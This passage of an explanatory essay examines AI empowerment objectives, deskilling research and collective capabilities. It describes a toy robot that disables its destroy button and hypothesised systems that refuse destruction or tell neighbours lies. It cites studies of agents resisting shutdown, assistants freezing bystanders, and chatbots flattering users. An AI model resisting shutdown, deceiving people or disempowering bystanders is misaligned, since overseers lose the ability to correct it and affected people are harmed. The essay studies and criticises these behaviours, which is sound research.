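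If she deals with the letter by herself and has a 60% chance of getting the outcome she wants, her power is log₂ (4 × 0.6²), or 0.5 bits. If the agent explains the options and carries out her decision, raising her chance to 95%, her power is 1.9 bits. The measure is therefore higher with an agent that helps her decide than with one that decides for her or with no agent. It also gives the agent no reason to block a choice just because it is expensive, since paying extra to stay near her neighbours counts as much as saving money.

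This result depends on the agent not knowing what Ana wants until she tells it. Suppose instead that the agent reads her messages, works out which reply she would choose and sends it without asking. If it were always right, she would get whatever outcome she wanted, and her power would be a full 2 bits, more than when she decides herself. Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, C depends only on the probabilities of different courses of events, so deciding for herself would count only if someone had added it to the list of possible goals.

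## How should an AI system weigh one person's power against another's, and against its own?

When Ana's agent improves her chance of getting the lease she wants, it may reduce her landlord's chance of getting the one he wants. An agent that measured only her power would not count his loss. A system that affects several people therefore needs a rule for comparing their gains and losses. It also needs a rule for weighing its own power, because people may find it hard to switch off a system that helps them a lot.

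### When helping one person disempowers another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants in small grid worlds where a user and a bystander walk towards goals and boxes can block their way. Each assistant learned to help only the user, either by maximising a measure closely related to her channel-capacity empowerment or by pursuing the goal she seemed to have. The researchers then checked whether the bystander's moves had less influence on where it ended up than they would have with an assistant acting at random. They tested each of four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts, and the table gives the share in which the bystander lost influence.

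| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander boxed into a corner, because freeing it never helped the user. Some assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps, and those pursuing the user's goal did so whenever the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so they had less reason to freeze it.

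The 96% is much stronger evidence than the figures near 50%. The definition counts even a tiny loss of influence, so an assistant with no systematic effect on bystanders could score around 50% by chance. The boxed-in bystander counts as disempowered only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. But the two objectives produced very different results with the same layouts and powers, so what a developer trains an assistant to do matters.

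One experiment suggests that people represented by a weaker AI model may not notice what they lose. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without consulting them. In two of the four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people represented once by each model, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's, a split that could easily be due to chance. If people don't notice such losses, a developer can't rely on complaints to find them.

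One remedy is to count the bystander too. When Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the 106 layouts where it had previously lost, with no significant change in the rest. But the user reached her goals less often. A plain sum also gives a powerful person's gain the same weight as an equal gain to someone with almost no power.

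### A total that favours the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently. They start with each person's goal-attainment power, I, in bits, and calculate the total like this:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + 2^(−ξI₃) + …)

Each term in the brackets measures one person's lack of power, so a larger sum means a lower total. The parameter ξ (xi) determines how much the least powerful count. With ξ at 2, someone with no bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds ¼, and someone with 2 bits adds 1/16. For two people, the total is 1.9 bits if one has 3 bits and the other has 1, but 3 bits if each has 2. Simply adding their bits would give 4 in both cases.

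The formula follows from a set of axioms, of which these matter most here:

- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who has which amount of power.
- **Disempowerment focus:** adding a person with unlimited power leaves the total unchanged.
- **Inequality aversion:** moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.
- **Limited trade-off:** some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up.

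Given the other axioms, either of the last two implies this formula, leaving only ξ to choose. The proof shows what follows from caring about inequality in this way, but it doesn't show that an AI system should do so.

Anonymity would make Ana's agent an unusual representative, because it would have reason to bargain for her landlord if he were frail and had fewer options than she does. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative in which the system serves its user but may not take actions that it expects to reduce people's total power in the long run. This rule suits a personal agent better, though it could still stop the agent from claiming a cancelled appointment ahead of someone with less power.

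### Protecting a person's last choice

Someone who loses a reliable choice between two things falls from 1 bit of power to 0. Heitzig and Potham prove that when everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to k other people can make up for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 2, this covers gains to up to three other people.

Four people with 1 bit each add 4 × ¼ = 1 to the sum. If one of them falls to 0 bits, she alone adds 1. The other three still add a positive amount, however powerful they become, so the sum exceeds 1 and the total falls.

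A fourth beneficiary changes the result. Five people with 1 bit each give a sum of 1.25. If one falls to 0 bits and the other four rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 4/64, or about 1.06, so the total rises. The break-even point is 2 bits each, a reliable choice among four things. The others have less to gain by this measure if they start with more power. When they start at 3 bits, even 48 people gaining unlimited power couldn't make up for the loss. But if someone else starts with no choice at all, giving that person more than 1 bit is enough to justify taking away the first person's last choice.

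*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which sets ξ to 1, compares this protection to minimal individual rights. But a right to decide where one lives wouldn't normally lapse because a fourth person would benefit. Raising ξ to 33 would protect each person's last choice against gains to about 8.6 billion others. The total would then depend almost entirely on whoever had the least power, and a tiny gain to them could outweigh heavy losses to everyone else. A separate rule against taking certain choices away would protect people more directly.

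The full objective applies similar formulas across time, so that a period of very low power counts heavily, and across possible futures, so that the system avoids gambling with people's power. The axioms would also allow plain averages, but Heitzig and Potham choose the more cautious formulas. Later moments count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a moment 100 steps away has 37% of the weight of the present, which is a short horizon if a step is a day. The system favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, in case the measure has missed something important.

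### What such a system would probably do

Heitzig and Potham prove some consequences in toy models, including the confirmation requests described earlier, and offer others as hypotheses without formal analysis. The locked-door simulation included only one person, so it didn't test how a system would divide power among several people.

| Expected behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Allow people to pause it, but usually prevent them from destroying it | Proof in a toy model with one person |
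| Split resources equally between two people, unless concentrating them produces far more power | Hypothesis |
| Withhold the means of self-harm unless harm is very unlikely, and be stricter about harm to others | Hypothesis |
| Gain power itself as a side effect of helping | Hypothesis |
| Sometimes give people false beliefs about one another | Hypothesis |

The last of these could happen where people would do better if they trusted each other more than they have reason to. Suppose two neighbours would each pay half the cost of a shared drain, but only if they were sure the other would pay too. A system could falsely tell each that the other had already agreed. Both would get the drain, and their measured power would rise because of the lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for differences between people's beliefs about each other and the system's predictions. That would discourage this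 lie, but not lies about other subjects.

The total doesn't include the system's own power. If the system does research and shares its results, it may understand and use findings that people can't, and so gain more than they do. Heitzig and Potham doubt that this is a problem as long as people gain too. This fits Bales's point that one party can become more capable without anyone else losing. But like London and Heidari's model, the measure doesn't count unused power. A system able to cut off everyone's money would score well if it predicted that it would never do so.

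A better answer, in a technical appendix, is for the designer to make the system assume a small, constant risk that it will break down or start working against people. The system would then count its own power over people, and their dependence on it, as dangers. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested this, and the result would depend on how large a risk the designer chose.

### Does preventing shutdown defeat the purpose?

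In the toy model of shutdown, a robot's help increases one person's power, and the robot can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. A working button gives her another choice, which raises her score, but she loses the robot's help temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it. Under most settings of the model, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. It may disable both if it expects her to pause it often or judges its help to be very valuable. In the earlier version of the work, the robot would also leave the destroy button working if it thought she was very unlikely to use it.

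This is an instance of a wider problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Elliott Thornley's proof that an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, given six assumptions about how it forms preferences and plans. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests existing agents for such behaviour by inserting shutdown requests into recorded runs. When agents don't comply, the reasons they give include putting the task first.

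Heitzig and Potham reply that their system would refuse to be destroyed only when refusing increased people's total power as the objective measures it, so the refusal isn't clearly undesirable. But that measure or the system's model of the world could be wrong, and that is when people most need an off switch. A robot that overestimates how much it helps would be especially likely to disable the switch. Heitzig and Potham's warning about wishful thinking also applies here, and they ask independent researchers to attack the whole approach.

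A stronger argument for refusal is that one person can disempower another by shutting down an AI. Suppose a woman speaks through an AI device and an impatient carer tries to delete it. She has good reason to want the device to resist. But her family and the law can protect her by settling in advance who may delete it, so the device doesn't need to judge for itself whether it is too useful to lose.

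*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that would prevent most of this. A corrigible system stays open to correction and shutdown, and one standard condition is that it must not stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all the conditions in every setting of a certain kind, including settings where the system can tamper with its reward. He therefore uses five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the shutdown button working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and, last, being useful. Max Harms, who has written about corrigibility with Potham, goes further. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary, Harms thinks deference to human control should be a system's only objective, because any other goal gives it a reason to resist.

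Human power could be the last priority in Nayebi's order. The system would then increase people's power as far as it could while leaving them able to stop it, even when it calculated that stopping it would be a mistake. But Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system can still do more harm than good. His guarantee of benefit assumes that the overseer switches the system off whenever that would be better, and Ana may not do so, since she approves everything her agent does.

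### What the total means for disabled people

Giving priority to people with the least power should favour many disabled people. The formula improves on equal shares because it can give more support to someone who gains less power from each unit, which is Sen's argument about conversion factors in mathematical form. Suppose a system has six units of support to divide. Each unit gives one man 1 bit of power but gives a disabled woman only half a bit, because so much of what she uses is badly designed for her. With ξ at 2, the best division gives her about 3.7 units and him 2.3.

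The priority disappears if support barely raises her score. Suppose there are two units of support, and each would raise her score by only a twentieth of a bit. The formula would then assign both to the man, even though she started with nothing. Kittay's daughter Sesha could be in this position if the system's model of her included few goals that she could pursue. More music and company might improve her life a great deal without changing her measured power.

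If the system underestimates a woman's rationality, it will score her power too low and so give her more weight when dividing resources, but it will also offer her fewer options. In the earlier example, someone only 2.7 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other would get about two options instead of 19. The system may also withhold more from her, just as it might have kept Perske's young man from his job at the punch press. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* predicts that a system will provide something that could be used for self-harm only if it considers the person "sufficiently rational".

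Because greater rationality raises the score, the system also has a reason to make people more rational by its own standard. It might explain things better or wait until someone has slept. It might also press a person to take a drug that makes her choices more consistent. Begon objects to justifying cures much like this in the name of dignity.

Someone must also decide who is included in the sum. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that identifying who counts as human will probably be difficult in large populations. The formula makes this problem worse, because every additional person with limited power lowers the total, and those with the least power lower it most. With ξ still at 2, three people with 2, 2 and 0 bits have a total of −0.17 bits. Without the third person, the total is 3 bits. If a system could influence who counted, or if people dropped out of the sum when they died, it could raise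 its score by losing the people the formula was meant to protect.

The designer therefore has to decide who counts in the total, in a way the system can't change. Basing that decision on rationality or measured power would exclude people like Sesha. People who die would have to stay in the total with very low power, so that no death could raise it. Births would still lower the total, so the designer would need another rule to keep the system from discouraging them.

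## Which losses of skill and judgement are losses of power?

An empowerment target that protects opportunities lets people leave them unused. If Ana never reads another bank statement, she has lost no capability in Nussbaum's sense as long as she could read one if she chose. But some opportunities depend on skills that fade without use, and after ten years with her agent she may no longer be able to understand a statement.

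Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine something similar happening in radiology after AI diagnosis becomes standard. Senior radiologists get little practice at reading scans alone and gradually catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, while junior ones learn from scans that the AI has already marked. They approve what the AI suggests, and the AI then learns from their approvals. The hospital still employs people with the authority to overrule the AI, but they have become worse at recognising when they should.

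People have given up skills to tools for thousands of years and regretted few of the losses. Hardly anyone misses doing long division by hand, for example. AI systems designed to preserve every human skill would keep people busy with chores that tools could do, so designers need a way to tell which losses of skill also take away people's power.

### Is a lost skill always a lost power?

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that technology can weaken people's moral skills. Following Aristotle, she holds that people learn to act well much as they learn a craft, by practising in situations that call for it. Someone learns patience, for example, by looking after people who try her patience. Technology that takes over those situations also takes away the practice. Her examples include care robots and automated weapons. A family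 that leaves all its caring to a robot may become worse at caring. Vallor doesn't think this loss of skill is inevitable, because technology can also give people more or better practice.

Avigail Ferdman's 2025 paper *AI deskilling is a structural problem* puts less weight on individual choices. People develop and keep their capacities only in surroundings where they have chances to use them, and Ferdman argues that AI can make those surroundings hostile. For example, advising an employee to write her own reports does little good if her firm sets deadlines that only people using AI can meet.

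*Who's in Charge?* takes a narrower view, counting a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill disempowers her only if the skill was integral to forming accurate beliefs, making her own value judgements or acting on her values. On this view, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS loses no power.

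Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez make a similar distinction in *Autonomy by Design* (2025). A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have lost nothing important if she produces better programs with AI than she ever did alone. They think it is much worse to lose control over one's decisions and values. They also describe people becoming less confident in the judgements they make without AI, a loss that an ordinary skills test could miss. Someone who has lost this confidence may accept a recommendation that she had good reason to reject. Ana may be starting to lose hers, since she always concludes that her agent decided better.

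The GPS example is convincing because the GPS works. *Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment by what happens to a person, whatever her underlying capacities, so a sailor who relies on a single receiver in mid-ocean counts as fully empowered until the receiver breaks. She then doesn't know where she is, and it is too late to learn how to navigate without it. She lost the power to cope with a breakdown years earlier, when she stopped practising. Ana's agent could also break down, become expensive or start favouring the company that runs it. The exception for skills integral to accurate belief doesn't settle such cases, because whether a skill is integral can depend on whether the tool is working.

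The two sides nearly agree about judgement. Vallor's moral skills are largely skills of judging what matters, so *Who's in Charge?* would also count losing them as a loss of power. The two sides can still disagree about other things a person might one day have to do without AI, and the answer there depends largely on how fast skills fade.

### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The clinics used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least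 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other changes at the clinics between the two periods could have caused it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes such evidence as a signal that needs testing. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

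A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies done before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after losing it. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it, but the before and after rates were about the same once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also calls the results reassuring.

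The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The two studies leave open whether experienced specialists lose skill within months. Even if the Polish doctors did lose skill, the harm depends on whether the AI stays on. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, so the patients most at risk are those whose doctor has grown used to AI and has to work without it.

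The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar library, a package of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it 67%. The AI group took about 23 minutes to finish the task and the others about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, or finding out why code fails, a skill programmers also need to check an AI's work.

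In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few minutes of AI help affects how people perform without it. Some participants worked through 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that had the answers ready, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped more of them (20% compared with 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

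This experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but kept weak participants who had copied answers from the chatbot. In a second experiment they screened everyone with an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a temporary loss of effort, since the test came straight after the chatbot was removed.

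How people use AI help seems to matter at least as much as whether they have it. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% of chatbot users who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores. The average participant with access scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain things gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access.

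Participants in these comparisons chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have preferred explanations. An experiment in high-school mathematics avoids this problem. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that Bastani and colleagues let some of about 1,000 students use GPT-4 freely while practising. These students scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that an AI tutor in the same experiment, designed to support students' own reasoning, largely removed the harm.

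Most of these trials concern people learning something new, whereas Ana managed her own money for years before she had an agent. The closest evidence for her case is a study of financial professionals that Buijsman and colleagues cite. It relied on self-reports, and people who used AI more heavily said they knew less about their customers' finances and about how to do the work unaided. The trials give more reason to worry about someone who gets an agent at sixteen and never pays a bill herself.

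### What do people hand over to a chatbot?

Judgement is harder to test than fractions, because there is often no answer key. *Who's in Charge?* looks instead at what people ask of an AI assistant. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They rated each conversation, from none to severe, for its potential to disempower the user in three ways:

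- **Reality distortion:** the assistant may lead her to false beliefs, for instance by confirming that a few technical glitches prove someone is spying on her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** she hands over moral judgements, for instance by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- **Action distortion:** she hands over actions that express her values, for instance by sending her partner a message that the assistant wrote.

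Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Each of the other two kinds appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all use.

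Claude enthusiastically agreed with what users already suspected more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and few pushed back. In one group of conversations, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, along with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying, and then came back for the next message.

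None of these rates measures harm. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a message ending her relationship and sends it unchanged. The message may say exactly what she feels, or something she will regret, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the conversation. The researchers compare this with a patient's dependence on a doctor, who controls her treatment and much of what she understands about her illness. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower her, but does so only by acting against what she would consider her own interests.

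The researchers looked for signs that the potential for disempowerment had become actual. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot, and people with a false belief don't know they have one. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so the study can't show whether anyone's judgement got worse over months of use.

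The researchers looked for change over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

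Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than average. Their ratings were also above average when they had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. People notice a message they regret sending more easily than a false belief they still hold. Training an assistant on ratings alone would therefore reward some of the conversations that put people's judgement most at risk.

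Developers often train on the scores of a preference model, which predicts the replies people will favour. The researchers gave one such model up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user. Picking the highest-scoring replies did not much change the share that were disempowering. This is less alarming than the raw ratings, but developers can't rely on ordinary training to solve the problem.

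Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most felt that AI had made them more capable, and even serious errors rarely made them use it less. One woman's chatbot was supposed to produce a presentation for investors and failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting, but she didn't consider giving up the chatbot. Many also worried about AI's effect on their minds. A man who caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum told himself, "You're getting dumb." Beacock and colleagues caution that feeling more capable may not mean being more capable in the long run. Participants in the experiments above could have recognised this difference only after they lost access to the AI.

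### Do assistants leave the thinking to their users?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how assistants behave when a user's agency is at stake. For each of six behaviours, an AI model wrote thousands of possible user messages, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Another model marked each assistant's replies out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. The table gives the average for 25 assistants.

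| Behaviour | What a high-scoring assistant does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information before answering | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even when it costs the user money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Declines to make a major life decision, even when the user wants it to | 39.2% |
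| Encourage learning | Guides a user who has asked for help without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser, and explains why | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest at respecting unusual values. Newer models were not consistently better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. The newest systems tested, such as GPT-5, have since been replaced, so the results are better evidence of how unevenly developers treat agency than of how today's assistants behave.

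The six behaviours don't all support agency in the same way. An assistant that gives a student the answer when she asked only for guidance ignores her request. An assistant that refuses to decide whether someone should quit her job also ignores a request, but earns a high score for it. Sturgeon and colleagues justify that score by assuming that nobody should rely on current assistants for such decisions after a single message. They also argue that a person should be the source of her own actions. Better assistants would weaken the first reason but not the second, which conflicts with letting people choose how to decide. This conflict is a good reason for developers to heed their warning against using the scores as a training target.

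Developers have also written their own rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave, which includes respecting people's choices, even ones Claude wouldn't make, and caring about their long-term flourishing. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, lets an assistant push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but leaves the final decision to the user. It also rules out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy.

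Asking what people would endorse on reflection works well for code and GPS, but less well when the skill being lost is reflection itself. If Ana's agent has shaped her standards for years, she may sincerely endorse an arrangement she would once have rejected. The agent also has to guess what she would endorse, and it may have been trained on ratings that favour dependence. A developer needs a test that relies less on the user's present approval.

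### Which skills need practice?

A skill needs practice if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Does the person need it to decide something important, or to notice that her helper is serving her badly?
2. If the helper failed or began working for someone else, would she have to do without it, because no other person, system or ordinary aid could fill the gap in time?
3. Would it fade without practice, and take longer to relearn than she could afford to wait?

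Long division fails the second question because calculators are cheap and everywhere. Navigating by the stars fails it for someone who sails near the coast, but passes for a sailor in mid-ocean with only one satellite receiver. She could practise in case the receiver fails, or buy a second one. Spotting growths in the bowel passes for any doctor who sometimes has to work without AI.

Knowing what one wants nearly always passes this test. A lawyer or a rival AI system can explain a lease to Ana, but neither can tell her how much she would miss her neighbours. Recognising bad advice nearly always passes too, because Ana would still have to judge any new adviser she turned to. Some evidence suggests that AI can weaken this kind of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study in which people checked claims more accurately with AI's help, but over several weeks became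 less accurate at judging new claims straight after using it.

The test is what a person can do with the help that would still be there if the AI were gone, so nobody has to manage alone. A blind woman can practise with her screen reader, and a man who has always gone through his bank statements with his sister can keep doing so. Making someone practise a skill she can't learn would be pointless and humiliating. She needs a second supporter who has the skill and can notice when something is wrong.

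Ana might reply that she is an adult and would rather spend her evenings on something else. An agent that refused to pay her bills until she had read her statement would be paternalistic in London and Heidari's sense. Begon would also defend her right to give up all control over her money.

This objection has little force when other people bear the risk. A hospital can make it a condition of the job that doctors do some examinations without AI, because patients will suffer if the doctors can't cope when the AI fails. An airline can set a similar condition for its pilots to protect passengers.

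It applies much more strongly in Ana's private life, where her agent should offer practice and let her refuse. The agent's defaults will still matter, because people often take the easiest help available. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solving logic puzzles asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. The study suggests letting people attempt a problem first, or giving them part of the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that giving people feedback about their own thinking led them to delegate less of it to an assistant. Ana could turn off any such feature. If she wants to stay in practice but knows she will be tired that evening, she could also commit in advance, as people do when they pay for a course of driving lessons.

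Some people will refuse all practice, knowing what they may lose. An AI system can still protect much of their power, for example by keeping their records in a form a competitor could take over and making sure another person knows their affairs. Forcing them to practise would add little to this protection.

Applied to what Ana's agent does for her, the test gives these results:

| What the agent has taken over | If the agent failed or worked against her | Does she need practice? |
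|---|---|---|
| Adding up her bills | Any calculator could do it | No |
| Booking appointments | She could telephone, or ask a friend to | No |
| Keeping track of roughly what she earns, owes and has saved | A new adviser could work it out, but she might not notice for months that she needed one | Yes |
| Judging whether advice about her money is good | A second adviser could help, but she would have to judge that advice too | Yes |
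| Deciding what she wants from her home | Nobody else could tell her | Yes |

Her occasional reviews give her little of this practice because she looks at decisions after the agent has made them, when she can see its reasons and hasn't tested her own. When the landlord's letter arrives, the agent could explain the new terms and ask what she would like to do before it recommends anything. She might then find that the agent predicts next year's rents better than she does but is no better at judging whether she wants to stay.

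## What must people be able to do together?

Once Ana knows what she wants from her home, her agent can bargain for it within the law. But if she wants the law to limit rent increases, she needs other people to want it too. The same goes for changing how a firm treats its staff or stopping the use of a technology. Everyone in a city could have an agent that serves them faithfully and a wide choice of private goals, without any group of residents being able to change the rules they all live under. The residents would be prosperous but relatively disempowered, in Kulveit and colleagues' terms.

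A measure of individual power alone can miss this loss, or even count it as a gain. Suppose a city is about to vote on limiting rents and the two sides are evenly matched. One vote hardly changes the odds, so each resident has about a 50% chance of getting the result she wants, whichever it is. Heitzig and Potham's formula for goal-attainment power gives her log₂ (2 × 0.5²), or −1 bit. If an AI system cancelled the vote and kept the present law, every resident's score would rise to 0 bits, even though together they had lost the power to decide. For the same reason, always serving tea scored higher than letting a woman choose her drink through an unreliable device.

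Personal agents may also draw attention away from shared remedies. The philosopher Queloz worries that personalised AI could turn political questions into matters of self-improvement, therapy or private prudence. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration* replies that politics always has a personal side. That is true, but an agent still affects whether its user sees the personal side or the political one. If Ana's rent goes up, an agent built around her private goals will look for a cheaper flat and has no reason to mention that forty neighbours received the same notice.

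A different agent might ask whether she wants to contact them. Andrew Hall, interviewed by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, hopes that AI can give everybody "a sort of political superintelligence" if people shape it well. That will depend partly on whether developers treat people's ability to act together as worth protecting.

### Capabilities that people have only in groups

Nussbaum's list describes what each person should be able to do. Ibrahim (2006), in *From Individual to Collective Capabilities*, argues that the capabilities approach should also account for what people can do only together. Her example is self-help among the poor. In *Collective Agency*, Ibrahim describes people who pool their resources and so gain capabilities that none of them would have alone. For instance, thirty farmers may be able to pay for a well that one farmer could not afford.

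*Groups and capabilities* points out that groups also influence what their members want. This could help with adaptive preferences. A tenant who has lived with mould all her life may learn from a tenants' association that other people get their walls treated. But a group can also teach its members to expect less.

Researchers disagree about whether the capabilities people exercise together belong to the group. In *Collective capabilities*, a LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns observes that people use the term "collective capabilities" in several ways and don't always explain it carefully. Jürgen Volkert, writing in the newsletter Maitreyee (2013), accepts that collective action matters but rejects the term, because members may see the same achievement differently and a group's goals differ from personal ones. D'Amato (2017) takes nearly the opposite view in *Human Capabilities and Collectivist Justice*.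 He wants aid workers to respect what a community decides for itself, even if it doesn't decide democratically or give everyone's agency equal weight.

D'Amato reasonably objects to outsiders who make aid conditional on their own values. But as an empowerment target, his position would let an AI system protect a village's power to decide while the women in the village had no say. Volkert's caution is safer. The target should protect each person's opportunity to join with others and influence what they do, as well as the group's ability to get results. An association that anyone may join gives its members little power if landlords and councils can ignore it.

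### What equal citizens need

In *What Is the Point of Equality* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers a way to decide which shared powers matter. She argues against the view that justice means compensating people for undeserved bad luck. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends disabled people a cheque and a letter explaining that their condition makes their lives less worth living. Even without the letter, people would be claiming help because they were inferior to others, and the money could not make up for being shut out of public life.

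Her alternative, democratic equality, concerns how people stand in relation to one another. Everyone should have the capabilities needed to escape oppressive relationships and to take part in society as an equal. Anderson groups the second kind under three roles:

- **Human being:** having food, shelter and medical care, knowing one's circumstances and options, and having the confidence to think for oneself.
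- **Participant in production:** having an education, a free choice of occupation, access to the means of production, and fair pay and recognition for one's work.
- **Citizen:** being able to vote and speak freely, and also to use streets, buses and shops and appear in public without shame.

People don't need equal amounts of everything. Each citizen should have the same number of votes, but society doesn't owe anyone free card-playing lessons, because being bad at cards doesn't make someone subordinate to others.

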